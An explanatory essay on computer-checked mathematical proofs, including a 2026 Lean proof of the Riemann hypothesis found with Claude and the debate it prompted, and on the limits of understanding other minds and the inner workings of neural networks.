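Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. They showed that this map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 small arrangements of countries, but that none of these arrangements could occur in it. If one did, they could replace it with something smaller. The new map would need only four colours, because it would be smaller than the smallest map that needs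 five, and they could then extend its colouring to the original map. So no map needs five colours. A person can follow this outline, but a computer needed more than 1,000 hours to check the arrangements one by one.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was really a proof. He thought a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it, and no one could go through the computer's part. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon who proves many theorems, then reaches results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. His admirers start to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer's result is similar, except that people have better grounds for trusting computers. Those grounds are empirical, so anyone who accepts the theorem must accept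 that some mathematical knowledge rests partly on experiment.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. He argued that a proof nobody can survey may still be a good proof, and that surveyability matters only because people have usually checked proofs by reading them. In 2005 Georges Gonthier put the whole four-colour proof into a form that a general-purpose proof-checking program could verify, which removed most of the remaining doubt. His version still gave readers no short explanation of why four colours are enough.

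### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that all these other points have a real part of ½. If so, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be.

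Alpöge could not fully explain the proof he announced. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. He wrote in the note that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he added that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

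He did not have to ask anyone to trust Claude, though, because every step in a Lean proof is explicit, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A language model that announced only "the hypothesis is true" would be in Simon's position, but anyone with a large enough computer can run a Lean proof through a checker that contains no language model.

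If the kernel works properly, its approval means that the theorem written in the file follows from the axioms. The kernel can't establish that this theorem is the one people care about. In Lean, the Riemann hypothesis states that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. It excludes 1 because Lean requires the zeta function to have a value everywhere, whereas in ordinary mathematics the function has no value at 1. A mistake in a detail like this can turn the problem into a different one. Somebody also has to check that the file doesn't add a convenient assumption to the axioms.

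Alpöge took the crucial definition from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, where specialists had already examined it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran checks on the proof with the help of Claude Code, another Anthropic product. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) record that the code compiled without errors, that its copy of Mathlib matched the official one exactly, and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The verdicts came from the kernels, and it would be worrying if they had come from Claude. Sutherland published the files so that other people could repeat the work.

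A kernel is also a program, so it may have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a flaw in Lean, since patched, could make a bogus proof appear checked. The remedy is to use several kernels that different people wrote in different languages, because they are unlikely to share a bug. One kernel that Sutherland used, written in Rust, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Old versions of two other checkers neither accepted nor rejected it because they didn't support one of its constructions, but a newer version of one accepted it.

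On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) stated "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then. Volunteers had written a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Two of the checkers that accepted the proof have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound. The result could be wrong only if several unrelated programs missed the same mistake or specialists misread a one-line definition. Both are possible, but a human referee of a long paper can't offer nearly as much assurance.

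People had already separated checking a proof from understanding it on a smaller scale. Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, had finished a proof so convoluted that he wasn't sure it was right, so he asked whether Lean could check it (Quanta Magazine, 2021). According to Lean's own website (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

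### Making the proof shorter and readable

Alpöge had said that the written proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that three days later he admitted the number was a joke, though he also said the code contained a lot of unnecessary material. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, again made with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to read. The other has about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, checked the shortest version with several programs and found no errors.

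The length of the first version was therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of the mathematics. But a person can't learn much from 76,000 lines of Lean either. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation with help from Claude and two other AI systems. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Both also rely heavily on AI, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full.

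The outline of the argument is already fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that specialists understand well. The estimate concerns a running total that measures how far the primes stray from their expected density. The proof shows that this total stays below about the square root of *x* over certain ranges of numbers *x*, one of which might run from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and that such ranges occur arbitrarily far along the number line. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part greater than ½, the total would exceed this bound somewhere in these ranges, so no such zero exists. The zeros that the hypothesis concerns are symmetric about the line at ½, so there are none to the left either, and they all lie on the line.

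The estimate is the difficult part. Rubinstein's analysis, as Root.cz describes it, connects the primes with elliptic curves and relies on objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These two properties are hard to combine, for much the same reason that a positive number divisible by 1,000 can't be smaller than 1,000. A reader who understands this much knows something about why the hypothesis is true, but couldn't reconstruct the estimate.

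By the end of November 2026, nobody had reported a serious error. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its million-dollar prize for a solution. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. They can read Masullo's proof but don't yet know whether it is right, which is roughly the reverse of their position with Alpöge's.

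### A paper and code that don't match

In September 2026 OpenAI released a paper and Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that the code does not correspond to the paper's argument. The paper therefore may not explain what the code proves, though readers would naturally assume it does.

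Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result stands, but the Lean check doesn't support the argument in the paper. This resembles the mismatch between how Claude adds numbers and its explanation that it carries the 1. The mismatch is easier to fix in mathematics, because the paper's argument may also be valid and someone can formalize it in Lean too.

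### The medallists and their critics

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that they included Terence Tao, who had been publicly optimistic about AI for years. The medalists hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They fear that companies that mass-produce proofs will destroy the conditions in which people develop new ideas.

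Timothy Gowers, another medallist, agreed with much of this but did not sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who want to understand so that they can solve problems, and he doesn't think the second temperament is wrong. Marcus du Sautoy's reaction suggests that such people exist. In a Financial Times report that Vedomosti summarised, he says AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that he would otherwise probably have died without knowing the answer.

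Gowers also gives an example of what the medallists value. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that the difference between two cubes is never a cube. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and saw that the next row was 6, 6. He found that *n*th powers always end in a constant row of *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. This didn't help him prove the theorem, but he understood the topic much better when he later studied it. A child can still learn this way from a problem that somebody else has solved. The medallists' stronger point seems to be that professionals may have less reason to spend years on a problem if they expect a company to publish the answer next month.

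Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejects more of the declaration. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested and rely on some proofs that no one person can fully absorb. Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, made a similar claim years earlier. Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* quotes him as believing that nobody, alive or dead, knows every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nguyen concludes that machine-made proofs will add to the tools available, and calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He notes that people use satellite navigation without mourning the old methods of finding longitude.

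Satellite navigation is a weak comparison, because its engineers understand how it works even if drivers don't. The long human proofs are a better one, but somebody understood each part of those when it was written, whereas perhaps nobody understood some parts of Alpöge's first version. Nguyen's argument shows that a mathematician can reasonably use a result without understanding its proof, but not that mathematics would do well if nobody understood the proofs.

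In the other response, Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but blames mathematicians as well as companies. Universities have long judged people by how many papers they publish, so they were already using the proxy before any machine became good at it.

None of these writers bases the case on whether the machine's proofs are correct. They disagree about what else mathematicians need and whether a flood of correct results will get in the way. The evidence from the weeks after Alpöge's announcement is mixed. Several people immediately started trying to explain the proof, and AI made the work faster. But Vedomosti also reports that Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found in October that an OpenAI proof had simplified his research without making clear why it worked. He doubted that anyone understood it even then.

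### What an explanation is for

Explanations make teaching faster and more reliable. Aristotle took the ability to teach as a sign of knowing causes. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero without any words, but they had a lifetime of chess to help them work out what was left unexplained. Complete beginners improved at sexing pictures of chicks after reading one page about what to look for. A pupil who knows why a move works can also tell when a small change in the position will spoil it.

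Mathematicians extend results in a similar way. If they know which step of a proof depends on a special property of the whole numbers, they can ask which other systems share that property. Abhishek Saha, of Queen Mary University of London, told WIRED that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it, and that understanding could help people develop the result into new areas and make further conjectures. But people may not always need to understand a proof before it can be extended. On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of zeta functions, although nobody had yet finished a readable version of the original proof. Root.cz notes that the new code compiles but assumes three outside results, which somebody still has to compare with the published theorems.

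A person has to understand what the statements mean to make that comparison, or to notice that a problem has been stated wrongly. Suppose somebody enters Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean as the claim that no whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Lean counts 0 as a whole number, so a program could refute the claim with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The kernel would correctly accept the refutation, but anyone who knew what Fermat meant would see that the statement should have excluded 0. Real cases are subtler. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is about a fluid on which an outside force acts. The official wording of the prize problem allows such a force, but the question is still open for a fluid without one.

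New questions may be the most valuable thing mathematicians get from an explanation. Understanding AI quotes Tao as saying that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected connection. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, hopes that a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports. Without that understanding, mathematicians gain little beyond certainty about something most of them already believed. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said that Claude's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem tells us nothing about mathematics, presumably because the main ideas were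 already known.

Mathematicians can teach a proof, extend it and ask new questions about it even if it is wrong. Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap that nobody could repair. Kempe's central idea was still useful. Heawood used it to prove that five colours are always enough, and Appel and Haken used a development of it in their 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem. Alpöge's first readers, by contrast, could learn almost nothing from the 17 million lines they had, though every sign is that the theorem at the end is true.

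Heawood found the mistake by understanding the argument, and for most of history mathematicians had no other way to look for mistakes. A kernel can now check the steps of a proof more thoroughly than Heawood could. People still have to read the statement, which for the Riemann hypothesis is one line long.

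## What limits the understanding of another mind or machine

People cannot inspect each other's thoughts the way they can inspect every step of a computer-checked proof. They have to go by what others say and do, and philosophers were arguing about how much this can reveal long before anyone built a neural network. An engineer can read every number inside a network, but this removes only some of the old limits.

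### Other minds

The problem of other minds is how anyone can know that other people have thoughts and feelings. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known answer in 1865. He noticed that when something affects his body, he has a feeling, and then his behaviour changes. If he burns his hand, he feels pain and cries out. When somebody else burns a hand, he can see the burn and hear the cry but can't observe the pain. He infers that the other person feels pain because he feels it himself when he burns his hand.

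Mill's argument that other people have minds generalises from a single case, his own. One case out of several billion gives very little reason to draw a conclusion about the rest, and Mill could never check a second one, because nobody can feel another person's pain.

Many philosophers now infer that other people have feelings because this best explains the evidence. Mill's neighbours had the same kinds of nerves as he did, shared his distant ancestors, and could describe pains that he had never mentioned to them. This makes sense if they felt pain too, but if only Mill did, he would be an exception that nobody could explain. This is a much better argument than the argument from analogy, but it gets weaker as the similarities decrease, so it is weaker for an octopus than for a neighbour. It is weaker still for a language model, which can describe pain fluently because it learned from people's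 descriptions.

Alan Turing met the same problem in 1950 when he asked whether machines can think. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or a person thinks is to be that machine or person. People follow what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of holding each other to this standard. He expected Jefferson to extend the convention to a machine that could discuss its sonnet sensibly, for example by explaining why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

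The convention is a way of treating people when proof is impossible. It gives no information about how somebody writes a sonnet. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply, would also pass Jefferson's examination.

### What "gavagai" means

W. V. Quine raised a different problem in 1960. He imagined a linguist learning a language that no outsider has studied. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an attached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The word could mean any of these, and pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

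The linguist could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the question requires a translation of the word for "same", which a rival could translate as "belongs to the same rabbit as". The speaker's "yes" would fit both translations. Quine argued that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still disagree. He concluded that there is no fact about which manual is right, which is a much stronger claim than saying the linguist can't find out which one is.

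Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never forces any science to accept one theory, and that physicists too choose the simplest that fits. In 1975 Gareth Evans pointed out that rival translations become harder to maintain once speakers combine words. A brown rabbit with a white foot has a white part, yet the speakers will refuse to call it a white gavagai. Someone who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" must then invent a complicated meaning for "white". The rival translation may still be possible, but it needs more and more of these repairs.

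Mill's problem is about experience and need not stop anyone from explaining a skill. Around 1940 Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos found that bats avoid obstacles by listening for echoes of their own cries. When they plugged the bats' ears or tied their mouths shut, the bats flew into wires. In 1974 Thomas Nagel argued that even a person who knew everything about a bat's nervous system would not know what it is like to be a bat. He may be right, but explaining how bats avoid wires doesn't require that knowledge.

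Quine's problem only partly affects explanations of skill. It arises when somebody says what a performer has in mind, such as a weakness on the king's side, or when a researcher labels part of a network. It doesn't affect claims about which part causes what, just as it doesn't change the two translators' predictions about what the speaker will say next.

### A chip that everyone understood

If people are hard to understand because nobody can see inside them, complete access to the inside should help. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's games console. Engineers know exactly how it works. It reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers, switches on the circuits that carry it out, stores the result, and reads the next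 instruction. The adding circuit contains smaller circuits that each add one binary digit, and each of these consists of a few transistors.

Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip starting up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded every transistor at every moment. They then analysed the recordings with methods neuroscientists use on brain recordings, to see whether these would reveal the chip's known design.

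They began by disabling one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damaging a small part of a brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others prevented all three games from starting. Only one or two of the games needed each of the remaining 385. Each transistor does some simple job, such as helping to add two digits, which one game happens to need while starting up and another doesn't, so it would be a mistake to call any of them the Donkey Kong transistor.

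Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest point on the screen, since neuroscientists often look for cells that respond to some property of a picture. A few transistors tracked brightness closely, but none of the five they displayed had anything directly to do with it. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the chip's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, affect its accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction. A method that reduces all the activity to a few patterns picked out the chip's clock signal, which is real but does little to explain how the chip processes information.

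None of this produced the explanation of the chip that engineering students learn. Jonas and Kording warn against reading too much into the comparison between brains and processors, because the two differ in many ways and the tests were crude. The chip was starting up a game, which involves many kinds of calculation at once. Disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single sum. They also note that someone who guessed the right structure could have tested the guess quite easily.

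The experiment is good evidence that access to a system's inner workings is not enough to understand it, and that a method can produce tidy, publishable findings about a system without explaining it. The experiment does not show that the chip is impossible to explain, since an explanation short enough for a textbook already exists.

Some networks are also simpler than they look. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe what all the units are doing at any moment. An investigator who finds those six numbers can ignore most of the detail.

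### Knowledge that does not shrink

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that networks with more complicated skills can be described so simply. They guess that nobody will write a short recipe for playing Go, based on a general argument about where a network's knowledge comes from.

An adult knows many facts about balloons that no principle connects: they are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. Such facts can't be derived from anything shorter. People know about roughly 30,000 kinds of object in this way, and a network that recognises objects as well as people do must hold much of the same miscellaneous information. In 2019 researchers could not readily shrink a network trained on a standard collection of photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Printed 50 to a page, those numbers would fill 2,000 pages, and a person who read them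 all would still not understand how the network tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording think it is misleading to compare brains and neural networks to a gas. Physicists can describe a gas well enough for most purposes by its temperature and pressure, without listing the positions of all its atoms. These averages lose little that matters because the atoms are interchangeable and keep no lasting trace of past events. But each cell in a brain may be different, and its connections may reflect events from decades earlier.

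The recipe for training a neural network, meaning its goal, its architecture (how its units connect) and its learning rule, can be described briefly. Anyone who understands the recipe can alter it to solve other problems. Lillicrap and Kording suggest the same approach to brains. The human genome contains at most about 6 billion bits of information, and a brain has about 100 trillion connections, so genes cannot specify the connections one by one. Biologists might understand how genes build a brain and how the brain learns, even if nobody ever describes everything that one person has learned.

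This is sensible advice to neuroscientists, but a recipe leaves out much of what users want to know. KataGo's developers knew its goal, architecture and learning rule, and were still surprised that it misjudged rings of stones. A long description can also be useful without being summarised, just as anyone can look up a word in a dictionary. If researchers could look up the part of a network behind a particular output, they could explain that output without summarising the whole network.

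### Two explanations of one small network

Trying to find the part of a network responsible for a behavior assumes that there is one right answer, but even a network small enough for a person to check by hand may have two.

The exclusive-or (XOR) function takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and returns yes when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a network computes it with four units in two pairs. Each unit outputs zero if its total is negative, as in AlphaGo.

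Each unit outputs 0 in place of any negative number. The counting pair has one unit that outputs *a* + *b* and one that outputs *a* + *b* − 1. The network subtracts twice the second output from the first. This gives 0 for the inputs 0 and 0, 1 for 0 and 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 for 1 and 1. The comparing pair has one unit that outputs *a* − *b* and one that outputs *b* − *a*. The network adds these outputs, which gives 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. It then adds the two pairs' results and answers yes if the total is above ½.

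Suppose a researcher looks for a part of the network that can do the job alone. She deletes the comparing pair and every answer is still right, so she reports that the network checks whether at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. A colleague deletes the counting pair instead, also finds every answer right, and reports that the network checks whether either input exceeds the other. Each has a complete mechanistic explanation of the behaviour and has tested it by intervening.

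Here the two could settle their difference by looking at the total, which is 2 when the inputs differ. One pair alone would produce only 1, so both pairs must be contributing. Other cases are harder to settle. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logic functions like XOR and used a computer to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits, meaning parts of the network, that each reproduced the behaviour, and several ways of reading a single circuit as a series of logical steps. When they started from algorithms and looked for matching places in the network, more than one algorithm fitted.

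They also asked whether a unique explanation is necessary. If the aim is to predict what a network will do, or to change it, two explanations that both succeed may be equally good. That is reasonable for XOR, which has only four possible inputs. For a larger network, it matters which explanation is right, because two explanations may agree on every case tested so far and disagree on the next one.

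### The cost of finding the responsible parts

Méloux and his colleagues could test every possibility because their networks were tiny. A network with *n* units has 2ⁿ possible circuits if every selection of units counts as one, so a network with 100 units has about 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion circuits per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

Finding the circuits inside a neural network may be slow even with the best possible method. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines tasks that researchers attempt, such as finding a circuit below a given size that produces the network's output without the rest of the network, and proves that many of them are NP-hard. Nobody has found a method that is always fast for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The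 difficulty remains when the network has few layers, or when a method settles for a circuit that is close to the smallest.

Finding a circuit that matches the network on all possible inputs is even harder than finding one that matches it on a single given input. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why researchers often find circuits that reproduce a network's behaviour on the test cases but fail on others.

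Some more modest searches are easy. Suppose a researcher removes units one at a time until the output changes, then puts the last one back. She now has a working circuit and knows one unit it needs. For 1,000 units, this takes at most 1,000 tests. The circuit may still contain hundreds of useless units, so she can't claim to have found the essential parts, but she can make a prediction about one essential unit and check it. She can also easily find every unit that responds strongly to one set of pictures and weakly to another, because she can test each unit separately.

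These proofs are about the worst case. A trained network might have a tidy structure that makes the search much easier. The clock network for addition did, and Nanda and colleagues worked out its structure without solving the general problem. Programs for solving NP-hard problems also often do well on the cases that come up in practice. Adolfi and colleagues accept these possibilities, though they think the experiments so far suggest that most networks are not so easy to search. Their proofs cover networks made of simple layers of units. Language models contain such layers, so the difficulty extends to searches for individual units in them.

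### Why short summaries have exceptions

Even after a successful search, somebody has to state the result briefly enough for a person to grasp. If a network has no exact description shorter than 2,000 pages, then any one-page summary must be wrong about some input, because a page that was right about every input would be an exact description.

A simple count suggests that many possible systems have no short description. A rule that answers yes or no on the basis of ten yes-or-no facts must cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of facts. It can answer each either way, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows only about 2⁴⁹¹ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so fewer than one rule in 10¹⁶⁰ can have a description that short. Training does not pick rules at random, and it often favours simple ones, so a real network may well have a short description, but nobody can assume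 so in advance.

Suppose Ana's bank summarises its network's decisions as "we refuse applicants whose repayments exceed a third of their income", and this rule matches 96% of them. The rule correctly predicts Ana's refusal, but it doesn't show that the network would have approved her at a different postcode. The bank could add exceptions, but each one would make the summary longer.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because it would then be the model itself and nobody would need the original. For serious decisions, she recommended using models simple enough to read from the start. Her premise is too strong, because a large network can compute something simple. For example, "add the numbers and take the remainder" describes the clock network's answers exactly. Her recommendation is still good where a simple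 model is about as accurate as a network, which she believed was common for records like Ana's, but no one has a readable model that plays Go.

### How well people could read networks in 2026

These limits don't settle how much anyone can learn in practice. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a short history of attempts to understand language models. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would represent one concept, but they found neurons that responded to a mix of unrelated things. They came to think that models store concepts in combinations of neurons, so that neurons 1 and 2 together might stand for a cat and neurons 1 and 3 for a chair. This would let a model hold far more concepts than it has neurons, since 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs. Researchers call this superposition.

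From 2023 researchers trained other networks to separate the combinations into features, like the ones that Lindsey and colleagues later traced in Claude. Within two years many were disappointed. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that seemed to stand for God might also be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no connection to religion. Even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can produce features that do well on some common measures. *Methodological disaster zone* also notes that the usual tool for finding features did worse than simple methods on AxBench, a standard set of tests for detecting and controlling concepts in a model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has many interesting results but no agreed framework for them.

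On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped persuade the field that neurons are jumbled, but now argued that he and others had misread the evidence. His main example is a neuron in an old image-recognition network that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. When Cammarata looked again at the pictures it responded to, he saw that they all contained a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

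"Cat or car" and "V shape" fit the original pictures equally well, like the rival translations open to Quine's linguist. Unlike those translations, the two descriptions make different predictions about foxes and dobermanns, so a few new pictures could decide between them.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that look jumbled have grown outwards from one idea. One neuron he describes first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron, in a large language model, responded to "pr", some strings of apparently random characters, and some Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words.

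In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With the help of newer AI tools, he now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70 per cent have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, he counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and estimates that about 90 per cent have one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

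Reactions ranged from enthusiastic to lukewarm. An OpenAI employee predicted that people would remember the work as a major moment in scientific history. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and some of the examples still look jumbled to him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the arguments in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work an important contribution but thinks some enthusiasts oversold it. He points out that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison.

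The change from 1.7 to 70 per cent at least concerns the same model. Choosing 500 neurons at random could produce an error of about four percentage points, far too small to explain the change. The standard of judgement is a much bigger worry, because an ingenious person or language model can find something in common between almost any ten texts. A stricter test would be to write the description from one set of texts and use it to predict the neuron's activity on others, including texts chosen to make the description fail. Cammarata called his figures preliminary, and as of October he had not yet published his technical paper.

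Even a correct description of every neuron might not explain how a network works. In Jonas and Kording's experiment, research methods failed to reveal how a processor's transistors work together, although engineers know exactly what each one does. Nanda also worries that a neuron that recognises pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron, so a list of meanings can't guarantee a complete picture. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need about 850 hours, or five months of full-time reading, to get through the list for GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards.

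Cammarata thinks the work gets easier as it goes on. He compares a network to a crossword, in which every solved clue helps with its neighbours, and thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to search for one vague thing in it, such as deception. He calls his most optimistic conclusion, that this may be most of what researchers need, "highly speculative". Dean Ball was among those most excited by the essay, but he writes in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in Hyperdimensional, that the problem is very far from solved. He compares the position to that of engineers who built working steam engines before anyone had a science of heat.

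### Principle, cost and present tools

Some limits are matters of principle, and better instruments would not remove them. One person cannot feel another's pain, and a one-page summary cannot match a network that has no one-page description. If Quine is right that rival translations can survive every possible test, that is another such limit. Rival explanations of a network are usually easier to separate, because researchers can think of an intervention for which the explanations predict different results. In practice, though, researchers may give up before they have ruled out every rival.

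The amount of computation required limits the search for the smallest circuit. Such a circuit exists, and in a small network a computer can find it by trying every possible circuit. The proofs by Adolfi and colleagues make it unlikely that faster computers will ever be enough for the general problem, but a researcher can settle for a circuit with some unnecessary units, or explain one output instead of all of them. Mathematicians faced a similar choice with the four-colour theorem, and let a computer do the part of the proof that no person could.

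Disagreement between maps of the same model may be due only to the tools. The failure to rediscover the processor's design was also due to the tools, since an explanation already existed. If Cammarata's work holds up, the same would be true of part of what looked like a limit in principle. Superposition seemed to imply that neurons were the wrong place to look, but researchers may have been describing them badly.

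The limits in principle and the limits on computing resources both apply to brains as much as to networks. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved that explaining a brain's abilities from its circuits would be intractable, even approximately, and even without the practical obstacles to studying a brain. Any argument from these limits that networks are incomprehensible applies equally to people.

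Current tools for studying brains are far worse than those for studying artificial neural networks. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, less than a tenth of the number of transistors in the processor, but nobody can yet predict all of its behaviour from the diagram. No one has a wiring diagram of a human brain. Researchers can copy an artificial network, change one weight and rerun it on the same input, but they can't return a grandmaster's brain to its state before a move and rerun it with one connection altered.

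It is easier to judge what a human expert feels than whether a language model feels anything. A person who wonders whether a grandmaster is anxious about a move can rely on what the grandmaster says, and also on their shared biology and similar childhoods. With a language model, the only evidence is the text and the activity inside the network, and nobody has established which kinds of activity, if any, go with feeling.
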